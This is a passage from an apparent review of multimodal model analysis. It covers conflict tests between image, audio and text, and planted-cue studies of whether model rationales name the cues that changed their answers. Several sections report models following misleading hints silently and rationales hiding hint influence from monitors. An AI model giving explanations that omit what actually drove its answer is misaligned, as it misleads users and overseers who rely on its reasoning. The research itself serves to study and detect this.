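The labels in M2Lens and POEM describe whether two inputs push the model towards the same answer, while redundancy depends on whether they carry the same information. Suppose every reviewer who smiles says "boring", every reviewer who frowns says "superb", and the model always follows the face. Anyone who knows this pattern can work out the model's answer from the words alone by reversing their sentiment. Redundancy is therefore one bit, as it was when faces and words agreed, but POEM would label every clip a conflict that the image dominates.

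Disagreement can also appear as synergy, as in the sarcasm example, where the mismatch between face and words determines the answer. POEM would handle that case badly. The face alone and the words alone each give even odds, so POEM would count the two answers as similar and label the clip a "complement".

*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with a similar case, in which a text praises a tidy bedroom and the picture shows a mess. It defines the four terms by the directions that image and text vectors occupy inside the model. Synergy defined this way can be negative, and the terms don't add up to the total. For questions that require looking at the picture, synergy alone was 3.56 times the total, so drawing the terms as parts of a single bar would make no sense. Amplifying the image-unique directions raised accuracy, but with one fixed rule for the settings, three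 related models gained 22–45% on average and none of the other 19 gained more than 3.4%.

### What bits add to case counts

Suppose a model answers "positive" for all of 1,000 clips, both when it gets the full clip and when it gets only the image. From the text alone, it answers "positive" for 600 and "negative" for 400. POEM's Sankey diagram would show 400 conflicts, all resolved in favor of the image. But because the answer never varies, neither input carries any information about it, and all four terms are zero by definition. From a chart of the terms, a user could conclude that the model has a fixed bias, whereas the case counts suggest that it follows faces. The estimators described above could miss this, because they also credit confident text-only guesses.

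A label shows which input the model followed in a case, but not how much its answers depend on that input. Bars measured in bits would let a user compare that dependence between models, provided all the bars were calculated with the same estimator and definition. They would also show how much of the information requires both inputs, which a count of conflicts can't show.

The terms describe the whole set, however, so a user can't click on a bar and open the clips behind it. Fang and colleagues also calculate scores for single cases, but these can be negative and depend on which other cases are in the same batch. They average each score over 50 random batches and use it only for ranking.

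One test of the ranking involved training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 examples, with triple weight for 389 cases where the model seemed to be missing a chance to combine image and text, and half weight for 746 where it relied on text. Accuracy on MMStar reached 64.3%, compared with 62.0% with equal weights and 63.0% with examples chosen by how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty. The scores therefore improved slightly on simple ablation for this model, but the same method lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%.

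## Conflict tests with image, audio and text: which source the model follows

Conflicts in ordinary clips are hard to interpret because nobody can be sure whether, say, a reviewer's smile is sarcastic or polite. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the conflict themselves. If they pair a photograph of a cat with a recording of a dog, the answer "cat" matches the image and "dog" matches the sound. If the model answers "cat" and a visualization attributes that answer to the sound, the visualization is almost certainly wrong.

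### Three inputs that support three answers

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, built 1,000 cases for omni-modal models in which the image, audio and text conflict. They sorted photographs, recordings and short descriptions into six categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, then drew each input in a case from a different category. A case might combine a photograph of a train, a recording of a piano and the sentence "The bird is squawking". The model chooses which of three options describes "what this example is mainly about". Each option matches only one input, so the choice shows which source the model followed.

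Eight of the ten models followed the image in more than half of the cases, including Gemini 3 Flash (82%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (72%). Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the text in only 7%. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, followed the text in 52%. Every model followed the sound in less than 21% of cases, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 did so in only 1%.

The question doesn't specify a source, so none of these choices is a mistake. People might also answer from the picture when asked what an example is "mainly about". The test therefore measures a model's default source, which could change if the question asked what could be heard.

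Yan and colleagues also tested the inputs two at a time. All ten models favored the image over both the text and the audio, and the text over the audio. With all three inputs present, Ming-Lite-Omni and Qwen3-Omni favored the text, although the pairwise results suggest that they should favor the image.

This is odd, especially for Ming-Lite-Omni, which almost never followed the sound. Suppose a model given only an image and text favours the image by 60% to 40%. If it chose an added recording 1% of the time and the other two shares shrank proportionally, the image would still lead by 59% to 40%. Ming-Lite-Omni instead chose the text in 52% of cases and the image in about 47%. The recording may have changed how the model chose between the image and the text.

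The evidence for this is limited. A five-point lead in 1,000 cases is only about 1.6 standard errors, and adding a recording also adds a third answer option. Keeping the same three options and replacing the recording with an unrelated sound would help separate the effect of the recording from the effect of the extra option.

### The same case in a complement-and-conflict diagram

POEM compares a model's answers from image and text separately with its joint answer. Covering three modalities this way takes three diagrams, one for each pair. Here is what they could show for the train, the piano and the bird, using invented answers that match the pattern in Ming-Lite-Omni and Qwen3-Omni:

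| Input | Model's answer | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Train | Conflict, image dominates |
| Image and sound | Train | Conflict, image dominates |
| Text and sound | Bird | Conflict, text dominates |
| All three | Bird | Not in any pairwise diagram |

Each diagram is correct about its own pair of sources. But when the model gets the image, audio and text together, it answers "bird", while a user who combined the diagrams would expect "train".

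A single diagram could avoid this by first sorting cases by the three separate answers: all agree, two agree against one, or all differ. It would then sort them by the joint answer. If we compare only the chosen classes, this gives 15 final groups:

- All agree: the joint answer is the same or different, which gives 2 groups.
- Two against one: any of the three modalities can be the odd one out, and the joint answer can match the pair, the odd one or neither, which gives 9.
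- All differ: the joint answer can match the image, the sound, the text or none of them, which gives 4.

Fifteen groups are too many for a first view, but leaving out which modality the model followed reduces them to seven. The diagram could show these seven first and all fifteen on request. The train case, where the model followed the text, would go under "all differ".

The diagram would still not show that the model followed the text only when the sound was present. Showing this also requires the three pairwise runs, for a total of seven runs per case. Six of those runs lack at least one input, and models sometimes hallucinate the missing content.

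Deliberately created conflicts can also reveal errors in the sorting. If the model is given only the piano recording and answers "bird", the diagram will show agreement between text and sound, but the researcher will know that the model misidentified the piano.

### Photographs, recordings and plain statements

A photograph of a dog and the sentence "this is a dog" differ in more than modality, because one shows the dog and the other makes a claim about it. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these differences in *Tri-PvP*. The image is either a photograph or a white card with a written statement, and the sound is either a real recording or a spoken statement. The text is always a statement. They built 2,000 conflicts about animals, emotions, environments and music, and presented each in all four combinations of image and sound format.

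The models gave free-form answers. A language model then classified each answer by which inputs it matched, and its classifications agreed with the researchers' on 97.1% of the 800 answers they checked.

The table shows how often five models followed only the image, and how often they pointed out that the inputs disagreed without choosing between them. The inputs came in the order image, sound, text.

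| Model | Followed image: photograph and recording | Followed image: all statements | Noted conflict: photograph and recording | Noted conflict: all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9% | 73.6% | about 1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 73.4% | 68.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.3% | 74.9% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | about 50% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 45.5% |

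When every input was a statement, only Qwen2.5-Omni stopped favouring images. This suggests that the other models favour images for some reason beyond photographs being more direct evidence.

The figures for noting the conflict are lower than those for Piao and colleagues' label "no bias" because that label also covers refusals and answers that list all three inputs without calling them contradictory. For example, 60.1% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers got the label when all inputs were statements, but only about three quarters of those acknowledged a disagreement. The share of all answers that mention a disagreement could be higher than in the table, because an answer such as "the audio suggests fear, but the face clearly shows anger" counts as following the image. Piao and colleagues also removed the reasoning that three of the models wrote before their final answers, so any disagreement mentioned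 only there isn't counted.

The order of the inputs had a large effect. When all inputs were statements, Gemma 4 followed the image in 74.9% of cases and the text in 5.1% if the image came first and the text last. If the order was text, image, sound, it followed the text in 62.0% and the image in 17.1%. Qwen2.5-Omni tended to follow whichever input came last. Piao and colleagues consider their main findings robust because the image is still usually the source followed most when they average over all six orders. That is reasonable for describing the models overall, but conflict diagrams built from different orders could show opposite results.

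They also conclude that most models respond more to photographs than to written cards, but more to spoken statements than to real recordings. The effect of speech is less consistent than this conclusion implies. With a photograph as the image, replacing the recording with speech raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 0.9% to 25.4% in Gemma 4. In Gemini 3 Flash, the same change lowered the share from 4.2% to 2.0% with a photograph and from 17.2% to 1.1% with a written card. Gemini 3 Flash can presumably understand a clear spoken sentence, so it probably didn't score this low because it failed to recognise the sound.

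As a possible remedy, Piao and colleagues changed how Gemma 4 chooses each token:

$$z_{\text{new}} = 1.5\,z_{\text{audio}} - 0.5\,z_{\text{full}}$$

Here $z_{\text{audio}}$ holds the model's scores for possible next tokens when it gets only the sound and the question, and $z_{\text{full}}$ holds its scores when it gets all inputs. When all inputs were statements, the method lowered the share that followed the image from 74.9% to 38.8%. The model committed itself less often, with the "no bias" share rising from 7.2% to 38.6%, but the share that followed the sound barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.5%.

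### Speech against an altered transcript

In the audio studies, the conflict is between speech and text. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a recorded sentence and a transcript with one detail changed. The speaker might say "three cats" while the transcript reads "five cats", and the model had to choose between the two numbers. Billa warned the models in the prompt that the transcript might be wrong and told them to answer from the recording, so following the text was a mistake.

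Billa measured text dominance with a ratio:

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{\text{answers that follow the text}}{\text{answers that follow the text} + \text{answers that follow the audio}}$$

Across 57,602 cases in eight languages, four models, all now old, gave these results:

| Model | TDR | Accuracy from the recording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 92.7% |
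| Ultravox | 48.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 77.9% |

The most informative comparison replaced the recording with its transcript, so Gemini and GPT-4o had two conflicting texts and the same information as before about which one to trust. The ratio fell to 1.6% for Gemini and 0.9% for GPT-4o, which shows that both models could follow the instruction when the evidence was written. Errors in recognizing the speech don't explain much of the gap, at least for Gemini, which was nearly always right when it had only the recording. These results are strong evidence that the same words had less influence as sound than as text.

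Gemini followed the altered transcript more often in Chinese (31.8% of cases) than in English (8.1%), while Qwen2-Audio followed it more often in English (69.2%) than in Chinese (56.2%).

Wording mattered too. Billa tried four prompts with Gemini on the English and Japanese cases:

| Prompt | TDR |
|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
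| Completely ignore the transcript | 7.9% |
| Transcribe the audio first, then answer | 33.0% |

Billa interprets this as evidence that lowering a model's trust in the text works better than making it process the audio more carefully. But there were only two options, so if a prompt describes the transcript as deliberately corrupted, a model can reject the transcript's option and choose the other without using the audio. Adding a third number that appears in neither source would expose this strategy, as would replacing the recording with one that doesn't answer the question.

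The same problem affects Billa's retraining of Ultravox. Training the language model on conflicts lowered the ratio from 49.4% to 25.5%, even for kinds of conflict absent from the training data. However, accuracy from the recording alone also fell, from 80.1% to 56.3%, close to guessing between two options. A model that can barely answer from the recording alone shouldn't be able to follow it in three quarters of conflicts. It may have learned to choose the option the transcript doesn't support whenever the prompt contains a warning.

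Training only the adapter that connects the audio encoder to the language model raised the ratio to 75.9%. Accuracy from the recording alone fell to 53.8%, so the model probably relied on the text because it could no longer use the speech. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for Billa's view that text dominance comes mainly from how the language model resolves conflicts.

### Blocking the text inside the model

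In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used conflicts from Billa's dataset to study what happens inside Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They replaced the human recordings with synthetic speech and identified the attention heads and neurons that mattered most for answering from text or from audio. They then replaced the activity of these components with its average.

Qwen2-Audio normally followed the audio in 33% of cases for questions about altered adjectives. Averaging out the text components at the text positions raised this to 82%, and averaging out the audio components at the audio positions lowered it to 13%. The corresponding figures for Ultravox were 37%, 92% and 4%.

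Cho and colleagues conclude that the text components actively suppress the audio. Their experiment shows that usable audio information is still present when the model answers from the text. But removing the text's information would produce the same result even without suppression, because the model would have only the audio left to answer from. Evidence of suppression would have to show that the text weakens the audio signal, not just that it outweighs it.

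They also tried an intervention called back-patching, in which they saved the model's late-layer vectors at the audio positions from one run and inserted them into earlier layers in a second run. The share of answers that followed the audio, averaged over eight languages and four kinds of conflict, rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox.

Cho and colleagues treat 50% as a balance between the two sources, but guessing also gives 50%. In most settings the result moved towards 50%, so accuracy on cases without a conflict is needed to distinguish balance from guessing. A few results are harder to explain by guessing. For German questions about time, for example, Ultravox moved away from 50%, from about 54% to 67%.

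Yan and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B to predict which source the model would follow. The probes' accuracy rose from about 50% in the early layers to about 90% in later ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Piao and colleagues found that probes on the same model were already close to their final accuracy within the first few layers. The two teams used different conflicts and answer formats, so a chart of where the model's preference forms may depend on the test as much as on the model. Neither team changed the vectors that the probes read, so these results don't show which layers determine the choice.

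### When text wins

In these studies, models usually follow text when it conflicts with sound. All ten models that Yan and colleagues tested did so when given only those two inputs, and in many of Billa's cases models followed the text despite an instruction to trust the speech. The studies disagree mainly about whether models also follow text over images.

Yan and colleagues describe the preference for images as a change from older image-and-text models, which earlier studies found to favour text. The change may be real, but they tested only omni-modal models on these conflicts, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the test. The presence of sound doesn't explain the preference, since the models also followed the image when the only other input was text.

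The task probably affects how much a model relies on text. A sentence such as "The bird is squawking" has no obvious connection to a photograph of a train, whereas a transcript is presented as a record of the speech in the audio, which makes it more relevant to the answer. Text in the question can also suggest an answer, as when LLaVA agreed both that a truck's door was open and that it was closed.

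The order of text and audio in the prompt accounts for much of the text dominance in Qwen2-Audio. Cho and colleagues found that the model followed the text in 70–71% of English conflicts when the text came after the audio, but only 47–50% when the text came first. Billa also put the transcript after the recording and found a similar English figure of 69.2%. Ultravox followed the text in 56–66% of cases in both orders, so order can't explain its preference.

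Models also differ under identical conditions, ranging from 16.6% to 63.2% in Billa's results. A label such as "text dominates" is therefore hard to interpret unless the display also shows the model, prompt and input order.

### Answering a question about sound from the image

In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) studied conflicts between image and sound in which the question specifies which source to use. For example, "Is there a cello sound?" asks about the sound, so the image should not affect the answer. Their starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-Omni further trained in reasoning. On 510 held-out test conflicts, 42.8% of its answers followed the audio and 56.6% followed the image.

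They measured the influence of each input by taking two real clips with different answers and swapping their images and sounds. This gives four combinations. For each one, they calculated the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". These invented scores are for a cello clip and a trumpet clip:

| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello image | +2 | +1 |
| Trumpet image | +1 | −2 |

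Changing the sound from trumpet to cello raises the score by 1 when the image shows a cello and by 3 when it shows a trumpet. The average audio effect, $E_A$, is therefore 2. The image effect, $E_V$, is also 2. Ma and Lin combine them in a Shortcut Index:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

Here it is 0.5, so the image matters as much as the sound, although it should be zero for a question about sound. A user who changed only the sound of the original cello clip would measure an effect of 1 and miss the larger effect with the trumpet image. The full grid shows this interaction and avoids blank inputs, which can themselves cause strange behaviour.

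On the final test set, the index for the starting model was 0.559. Ma and Lin then trained it on these four-way grids from other clips. Each question was about either the sound or the image, and the correct answer came from the clip that supplied it. Retraining the whole language model lowered the index to 0.224. Training only a small set of added weights raised the share of responses that followed the audio to 61.3% and lowered the share that followed the image to 30.5%. The remaining 8.2% had no readable answer.

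For comparison, Ma and Lin trained one model on examples with a missing input instead of a contradictory one, and it followed the audio in only 43.8% of conflicts. They trained another to report a mismatch, and it followed the audio in 33.6%, partly because it often reported a mismatch instead of answering. So the improvement required both real contradictions and labels based on the source named in the question. It also transferred to everyday sounds. On 160 conflicts from a dataset they had not used for training, the fully retrained model followed the audio in 62.5%, up from 44.4%.

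Ma and Lin outline how to extend the grid to more inputs. Taking the image, the sound and the text each from either of two clips gives eight combinations. Comparing them would show whether a sound changes the balance between image and text, as it may in Ming-Lite-Omni. Every run would contain all three inputs, unlike most of the runs behind a POEM-style diagram.

### Displaying evidence from raw sound

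An interactive display for an omni-modal model would need to link the model's answer to moments in the recording. M2Lens charts extracted measurements such as pitch, and POEM leaves out the voice. For raw sound, a tool could place signed scores, like those in MALT, along a spectrogram and let the user play the highlighted part. If the tool attributed the answer "trumpet" to two seconds of audio, the user could then swap in another soundtrack and check whether the answer changed.

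Researchers could test such a display on deliberately conflicting inputs before anyone used it on ordinary clips. If the image shows a cello, the recording contains a trumpet and the model answers "trumpet", the high scores should fall on the trumpet notes. The test would also have to set tone of voice against the words spoken, which none of the speech conflicts here do. Billa changed the words, as did Cho and colleagues. Piao and colleagues set emotional recordings against faces and sentences about emotion, but not against conflicting words in the same voice. For the reviewer who says "boring", researchers could record that word in a flat voice and a delighted one, keep the image and transcript the same, and check whether both the answer and the highlighted sound change.

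## Planted-cue tests: whether written reasons name what changed the answer

A conflict test shows which source a model followed, but not whether the model's rationale would have told a user the same thing. Every display of rationales depends on that. POEM's pattern table, for example, can count only the evidence that a model wrote down. Researchers can test how much goes missing by planting a cue and measuring its effect:

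1. They ask a question that the model answers correctly.
2. They add a cue that favours a particular wrong option, such as the sentence "I think the answer is C", and change nothing else.
3. They check whether the model switches to that option.
4. If it does, they check whether the rationale mentions the cue.

Suppose researchers paste a one-star graphic into the corner of a clip that a model had labeled positive. If the answer changes to "negative" and only the reviewer's words appear in the new rationale, the rationale is unfaithful because it omits the graphic. Some models change their answers by chance, so careful researchers run the model several times on both versions of the clip.

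### Which cues models mention

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared cues in text with cues in images. They used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. They kept only cues that made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each rationale relied on the cue, mentioned it but discarded it, or never mentioned it.

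Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 (now an old model), mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the models trained this way mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or position.

Modality may not be the main reason models acknowledge some cues and not others, since they treated two image cues differently. In a dataset where a bird's surroundings hint at whether it is a water bird, models often acknowledged using the surroundings. In a dataset of celebrity faces, none acknowledged using a person's gender to judge hair colour, though many mentioned gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models acknowledge using a cue when it seems reasonable to use.

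Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) also suggest, in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, that the type of cue matters. They gave models maths problems contained entirely in an image, along with a misleading hint such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." For most hints, moving the words from the prompt into the image made little difference to how much they influenced the model or how easily another model could detect that influence. Balasubramanian and colleagues did find a difference for written hints, so the evidence is mixed.

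Models may therefore be least likely to mention wordless cues that nobody would offer as a reason, such as a thick line, though neither study tested this. For example, they may mention a smile more reliably than a graphic in the corner, because a smile is ordinary evidence about someone's opinion.

### Fewer silent errors, but more errors

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked whether models that mention misleading cues more often also resist them better. In one image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified an eight-sided polygon as purple. When the researchers added either marks to the image or a text hint favouring "red", the model wrongly called the polygon red and mentioned neither the marks nor the hint.

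The researchers count a targeted error when the model chooses the wrong option that a cue favours. The error is silent if the rationale mentions no cue. If $T$ is the rate of targeted errors and $a$ is the share of them whose rationales mention a cue, the rate of silent errors is

$$S = T(1-a)$$

Silent errors can therefore become rarer while errors become more common, which can make a model look much more reliable to someone who tracks only silent errors. Qwen2.5-VL answered 50 of 100 polygon scenes correctly without cues. On those 50 scenes, it made 44 targeted errors (88%) with image marks alone, of which 40 were silent (80% of scenes). When the researchers added a text hint for the same wrong option, targeted errors rose to 49 (98%), an increase of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 18). Silent errors fell to 6 (12%), a decrease of 68 points (56 to 80).

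Most of the new mentions were of the text hint. Of the rationales for the 49 errors, 35 mentioned only the text hint, three only the image marks, five both and six neither.

The table gives the results for all four open-weight models, on polygons and on photographs with recoloured objects. Each row includes only scenes that the model answered correctly without cues.

| Task and model | Scenes | Errors with marks only | Silent | Errors with marks and text | Silent |
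|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5 | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5 | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma 3 | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL | 68 | 19 | 19 | 57 | 49–50 |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5 | 41 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| Photographs, Gemma 3 | 26 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 23 |

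On polygons, three models made more errors overall but fewer silent ones. On photographs, total errors and silent errors both increased for every model. How often a model mentions a cue also depends heavily on the task. With marks alone, InternVL3.5 mentioned them in 27 of its 31 polygon errors but in none of its 12 photograph errors.

A mention doesn't show whether the model followed the cue. With both cues present, Qwen3.5 mentioned at least one in all 48 polygon scenes but chose the wrong option in only 24 of them.

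Smaller runs with both cues showed that newer closed models can also follow cues without mentioning them. GPT-6-luna did so on 19 of 22 questions about art style or visual similarity. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. The test conditions differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues present their main result as a counterexample and don't claim that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it. The text hint strengthened the case for the wrong answer, repeated what the marks indicated, and was easier to mention, so the experiment can't separate these effects. They also chose the main comparison after the fact. When they corrected for all 24 comparisons of this kind, the interval for the rise in errors included zero. The fall in silent errors is too large for that correction to matter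 much.

The labels seem sound. A language model judged whether each rationale mentioned a cue, and it agreed with people's final labels in 54 of 55 checks for image cues and all 58 for text cues. The marks changed Qwen2.5-VL's answers, so they affected its processing in some way, but we can't tell from the study whether it could have described them if asked.

Telling the models to give their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, this eliminated all six of Qwen2.5-VL's silent errors, but its total number of errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, its error rate rose from 83% to 95%. A tool that added this request to its prompt might get more informative rationales, but these results give no reason to expect better answers.

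### Checking the visual evidence inside a rationale

Some models zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. A display can show these crops beside the text, where they look like direct evidence for the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this with two models on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. In one condition, they kept the written reasoning and replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the image. In the other, they kept the crops and used GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the text. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

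| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignored the crops. However, the text the researchers kept may already have stated what the original crop showed, making the crop unnecessary, and the full image was still available. The researchers seem right to describe the test as a diagnostic probe rather than strict causal identification.

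GPT-4o also rated whether the crops supported the model's answer, and judged that they did in 50% of DeepEyes's cases and 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The researchers then trained a model with a reward for small crops that contained enough information to answer the question. The share rose to 61%, and wrong crops now lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while mistakes in the text still lowered it by 17.8 points.

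*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) checks the written steps instead. A language model identifies which sentences in a rationale describe the image, then judges whether each description is correct. ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, got 8.4%, 13.4% and 22.0% of its descriptions wrong on three benchmarks. The best judge model's counts of descriptive sentences correlated with people's counts at 0.93, but its counts of wrong descriptions correlated at only 0.69.

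Uppaal and colleagues call a correct description "visually faithful", but it can still be unfaithful in the sense of not naming what determined the answer. For example, the reviewer may be smiling, as described, even if the star graphic determined the answer. Their check could still help in POEM by flagging a "smile" that is really a grimace.

They also had the model rewrite wrong descriptions before it continued reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the mistakes, the error rate for descriptions on one benchmark fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and the accuracy of the answers rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B found them, accuracy dropped to 32.0%, even though the error rate for descriptions fell to 2.1%.

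A rationale can also fit the answer better than it fits the image. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Large models wrote rationales to train smaller ones. In samples of these, 98.1–100% of the rationales supported the given answer, but only 79.9–85.6% were grounded in the image, meaning that the image supported their claims. The high support for the answer is unsurprising because the large models had the correct answer when they wrote the rationales, as did the model that wrote POEM's worked examples. The automatic judge of grounding agreed only moderately with people and was usually stricter than they were, so the real gap may be smaller.

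The same researchers tested whether the evidence cited in a rationale affected the model's answer. They used an image editor to weaken that evidence, then checked whether the model became less confident in the answer. Training on the large models' rationales raised the average share of grounded rationales from 61.5% to 79.3%. But on average, the trained models were less likely than the untrained ones to lose confidence when the researchers weakened the evidence. The edits may have changed other things in the image, and people judged only 74.9% of them successful. Even so, the result suggests that training can improve a model's descriptions of an image without making them better indicators of what influenced its answers.

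### What a pattern table would count

Suppose POEM received Qwen2.5-VL's 49 rationales from the polygon errors with both cues, and extracted every piece of evidence perfectly. Its table would include these rows:

| Evidence | Rationales |
|---|---|
| Text hint | 40 |
| Image marks | 8 |
| Text hint and image marks | 5 |

A user would probably conclude that the text hint mattered about five times as much as the marks. But the marks alone had produced 44 errors on the same scenes. Although the text hint may have been just as powerful on its own, the user can't tell from the counts how strong the marks were. If the user looked only at the errors from marks alone, the table would list the marks in four of 44 rationales, and a minimum support of five would remove that row.

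Better parsing can't solve this problem. Let $N_I$ and $N_T$ be the numbers of answers that image and text cues influenced, and let $m_I$ and $m_T$ be the shares of those answers whose rationales mention the cue. Leaving aside mentions of cues that had no influence, the ratio of the two counts in the table is

$$\frac{n_I}{n_T} = \frac{N_I}{N_T} \times \frac{m_I}{m_T}$$

If image cues and text cues each influenced 100 answers, but rationales mentioned 10% of the image cues and 80% of the text cues, the table would show 10 image cues and 80 text cues. The counts give the right ratio only if models mention both kinds at the same rate. A user can't correct the counts by a fixed factor either, because the share of cues mentioned can change as much as it did for InternVL3.5 between polygons and photographs.

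Text that influences an answer can also appear in the table as visual evidence. When a text hint led Qwen2.5-VL to call the purple polygon red, POEM would have recorded "red polygon" as visual evidence. A user might then conclude that the model recognises colours poorly, although it had identified purple correctly without the hint. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes similar cases in which a model given a target answer invented values from the image and made arithmetic mistakes to reach it.

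Sánchez Villegas and colleagues show how hard such cases are to spot. They had a second model read the rationales for the maths problems. In one task, they told it there might be a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, they didn't mention hints and asked whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the image. The second task was harder when the rationales came from models trained to reason, because their long, fluent rationales could make the hinted answer look like a careful reading of the diagram. It was easier with the other models' rationales, which rarely mentioned the hint but were short and often contradicted the picture. A POEM user is usually in the second situation, since nobody tells them which cue to look for.

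### Incomplete reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a rationale that omits a cue may be incomplete but not unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network. In experiments on text-only questions, they generated many rationales for each question. When the cue was a hint from a professor, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 rationales. For two less natural cues, generating more rationales made little difference.

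This shows that the model can mention the hint, but that is little reassurance to someone who reads one rationale per case. If each rationale has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, there is a $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, chance that at least one of 16 does so, but a tool that displays only one rationale would show no mention of the hint nine times out of ten.

Their stronger evidence comes from taking a rationale that the model had written with the hint present and supplying it with the original question, without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer rose, so the rationale had carried some of the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the hint.

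The rationale may have done this simply by indicating an answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested that possibility on 50 photographs with misleading cues. Qwen2.5-VL got three right with its original rationales and 30 right with rationales from its own runs without cues. It got 38 right with only the answers from those runs, and one right with the rationales edited to remove the answer. The edited rationales were mostly generic, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning would be useless. But it does show that replacing the rationale can change the answer even if the reasoning in it contributes little.

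A cue omitted from a written reason is also missing from a pattern table, whether we call the omission unfaithful or incomplete. The model may still have mentioned the cue in text that the tool doesn't display. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of language models, found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking traces, the working it writes before answering, but in none of its final answers. A tool that read only the final explanation would miss all of these acknowledgements. The measured rates also depend on the judging method, since two automatic methods in the same study gave overall figures of 69.7% and 82.6%.

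### Uses that survive

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recommend against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but they support using it for communication and monitoring. The evidence fits that position, since written reasoning is a poor basis for ranking modalities by how much they influence the answer but can reveal other problems.

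A model's written reasons can show that it has misunderstood the task. The engineer who used POEM on cooking videos noticed that the model had misunderstood what the classes meant, and adding definitions helped. The engineer didn't need a complete list of what had influenced each answer to notice this.

Rationales can also contain false claims about the image, which a user can spot by looking at the image. To find out whether a misreading caused the wrong answer or only justified it, the user can remove any suspicious cue and run the model again. False claims can do harm in either case, because the model may rely on them later in its reasoning instead of checking the image. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tests ways to prevent this. Steering the model's attention was ineffective, and prompting it to check made it overcorrect. Training on examples of recovery from false statements worked better.

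Sudden reversals are another useful warning. Balasubramanian and colleagues found rationales in which the model reasoned towards the correct answer and then abruptly chose the other one, and this happened more often when a cue favoured the wrong answer. A user can search for these reversals without knowing what the cue was. But they were less common with image cues, so this method is also weaker for the cues that rationales omit most often.

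For the remaining cases, a tool could use planted cues to estimate how often rationales mention a cue that changed the answer. Suppose researchers add a one-star graphic to 100 clips, 40 answers change to "negative", and four of those 40 rationales mention the graphic, a rate of 10%. If models mention naturally occurring graphics at the same rate, three mentions in a pattern table for ordinary clips would suggest about 30 affected answers. With only 40 changed answers, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 4% to 23%, so the three mentions could represent between 13 and 76 answers. Even this rough estimate would give the user a reason not to dismiss the graphic as a rare detail.

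## Graphionale and expert trials: what people gain from drawn reasoning

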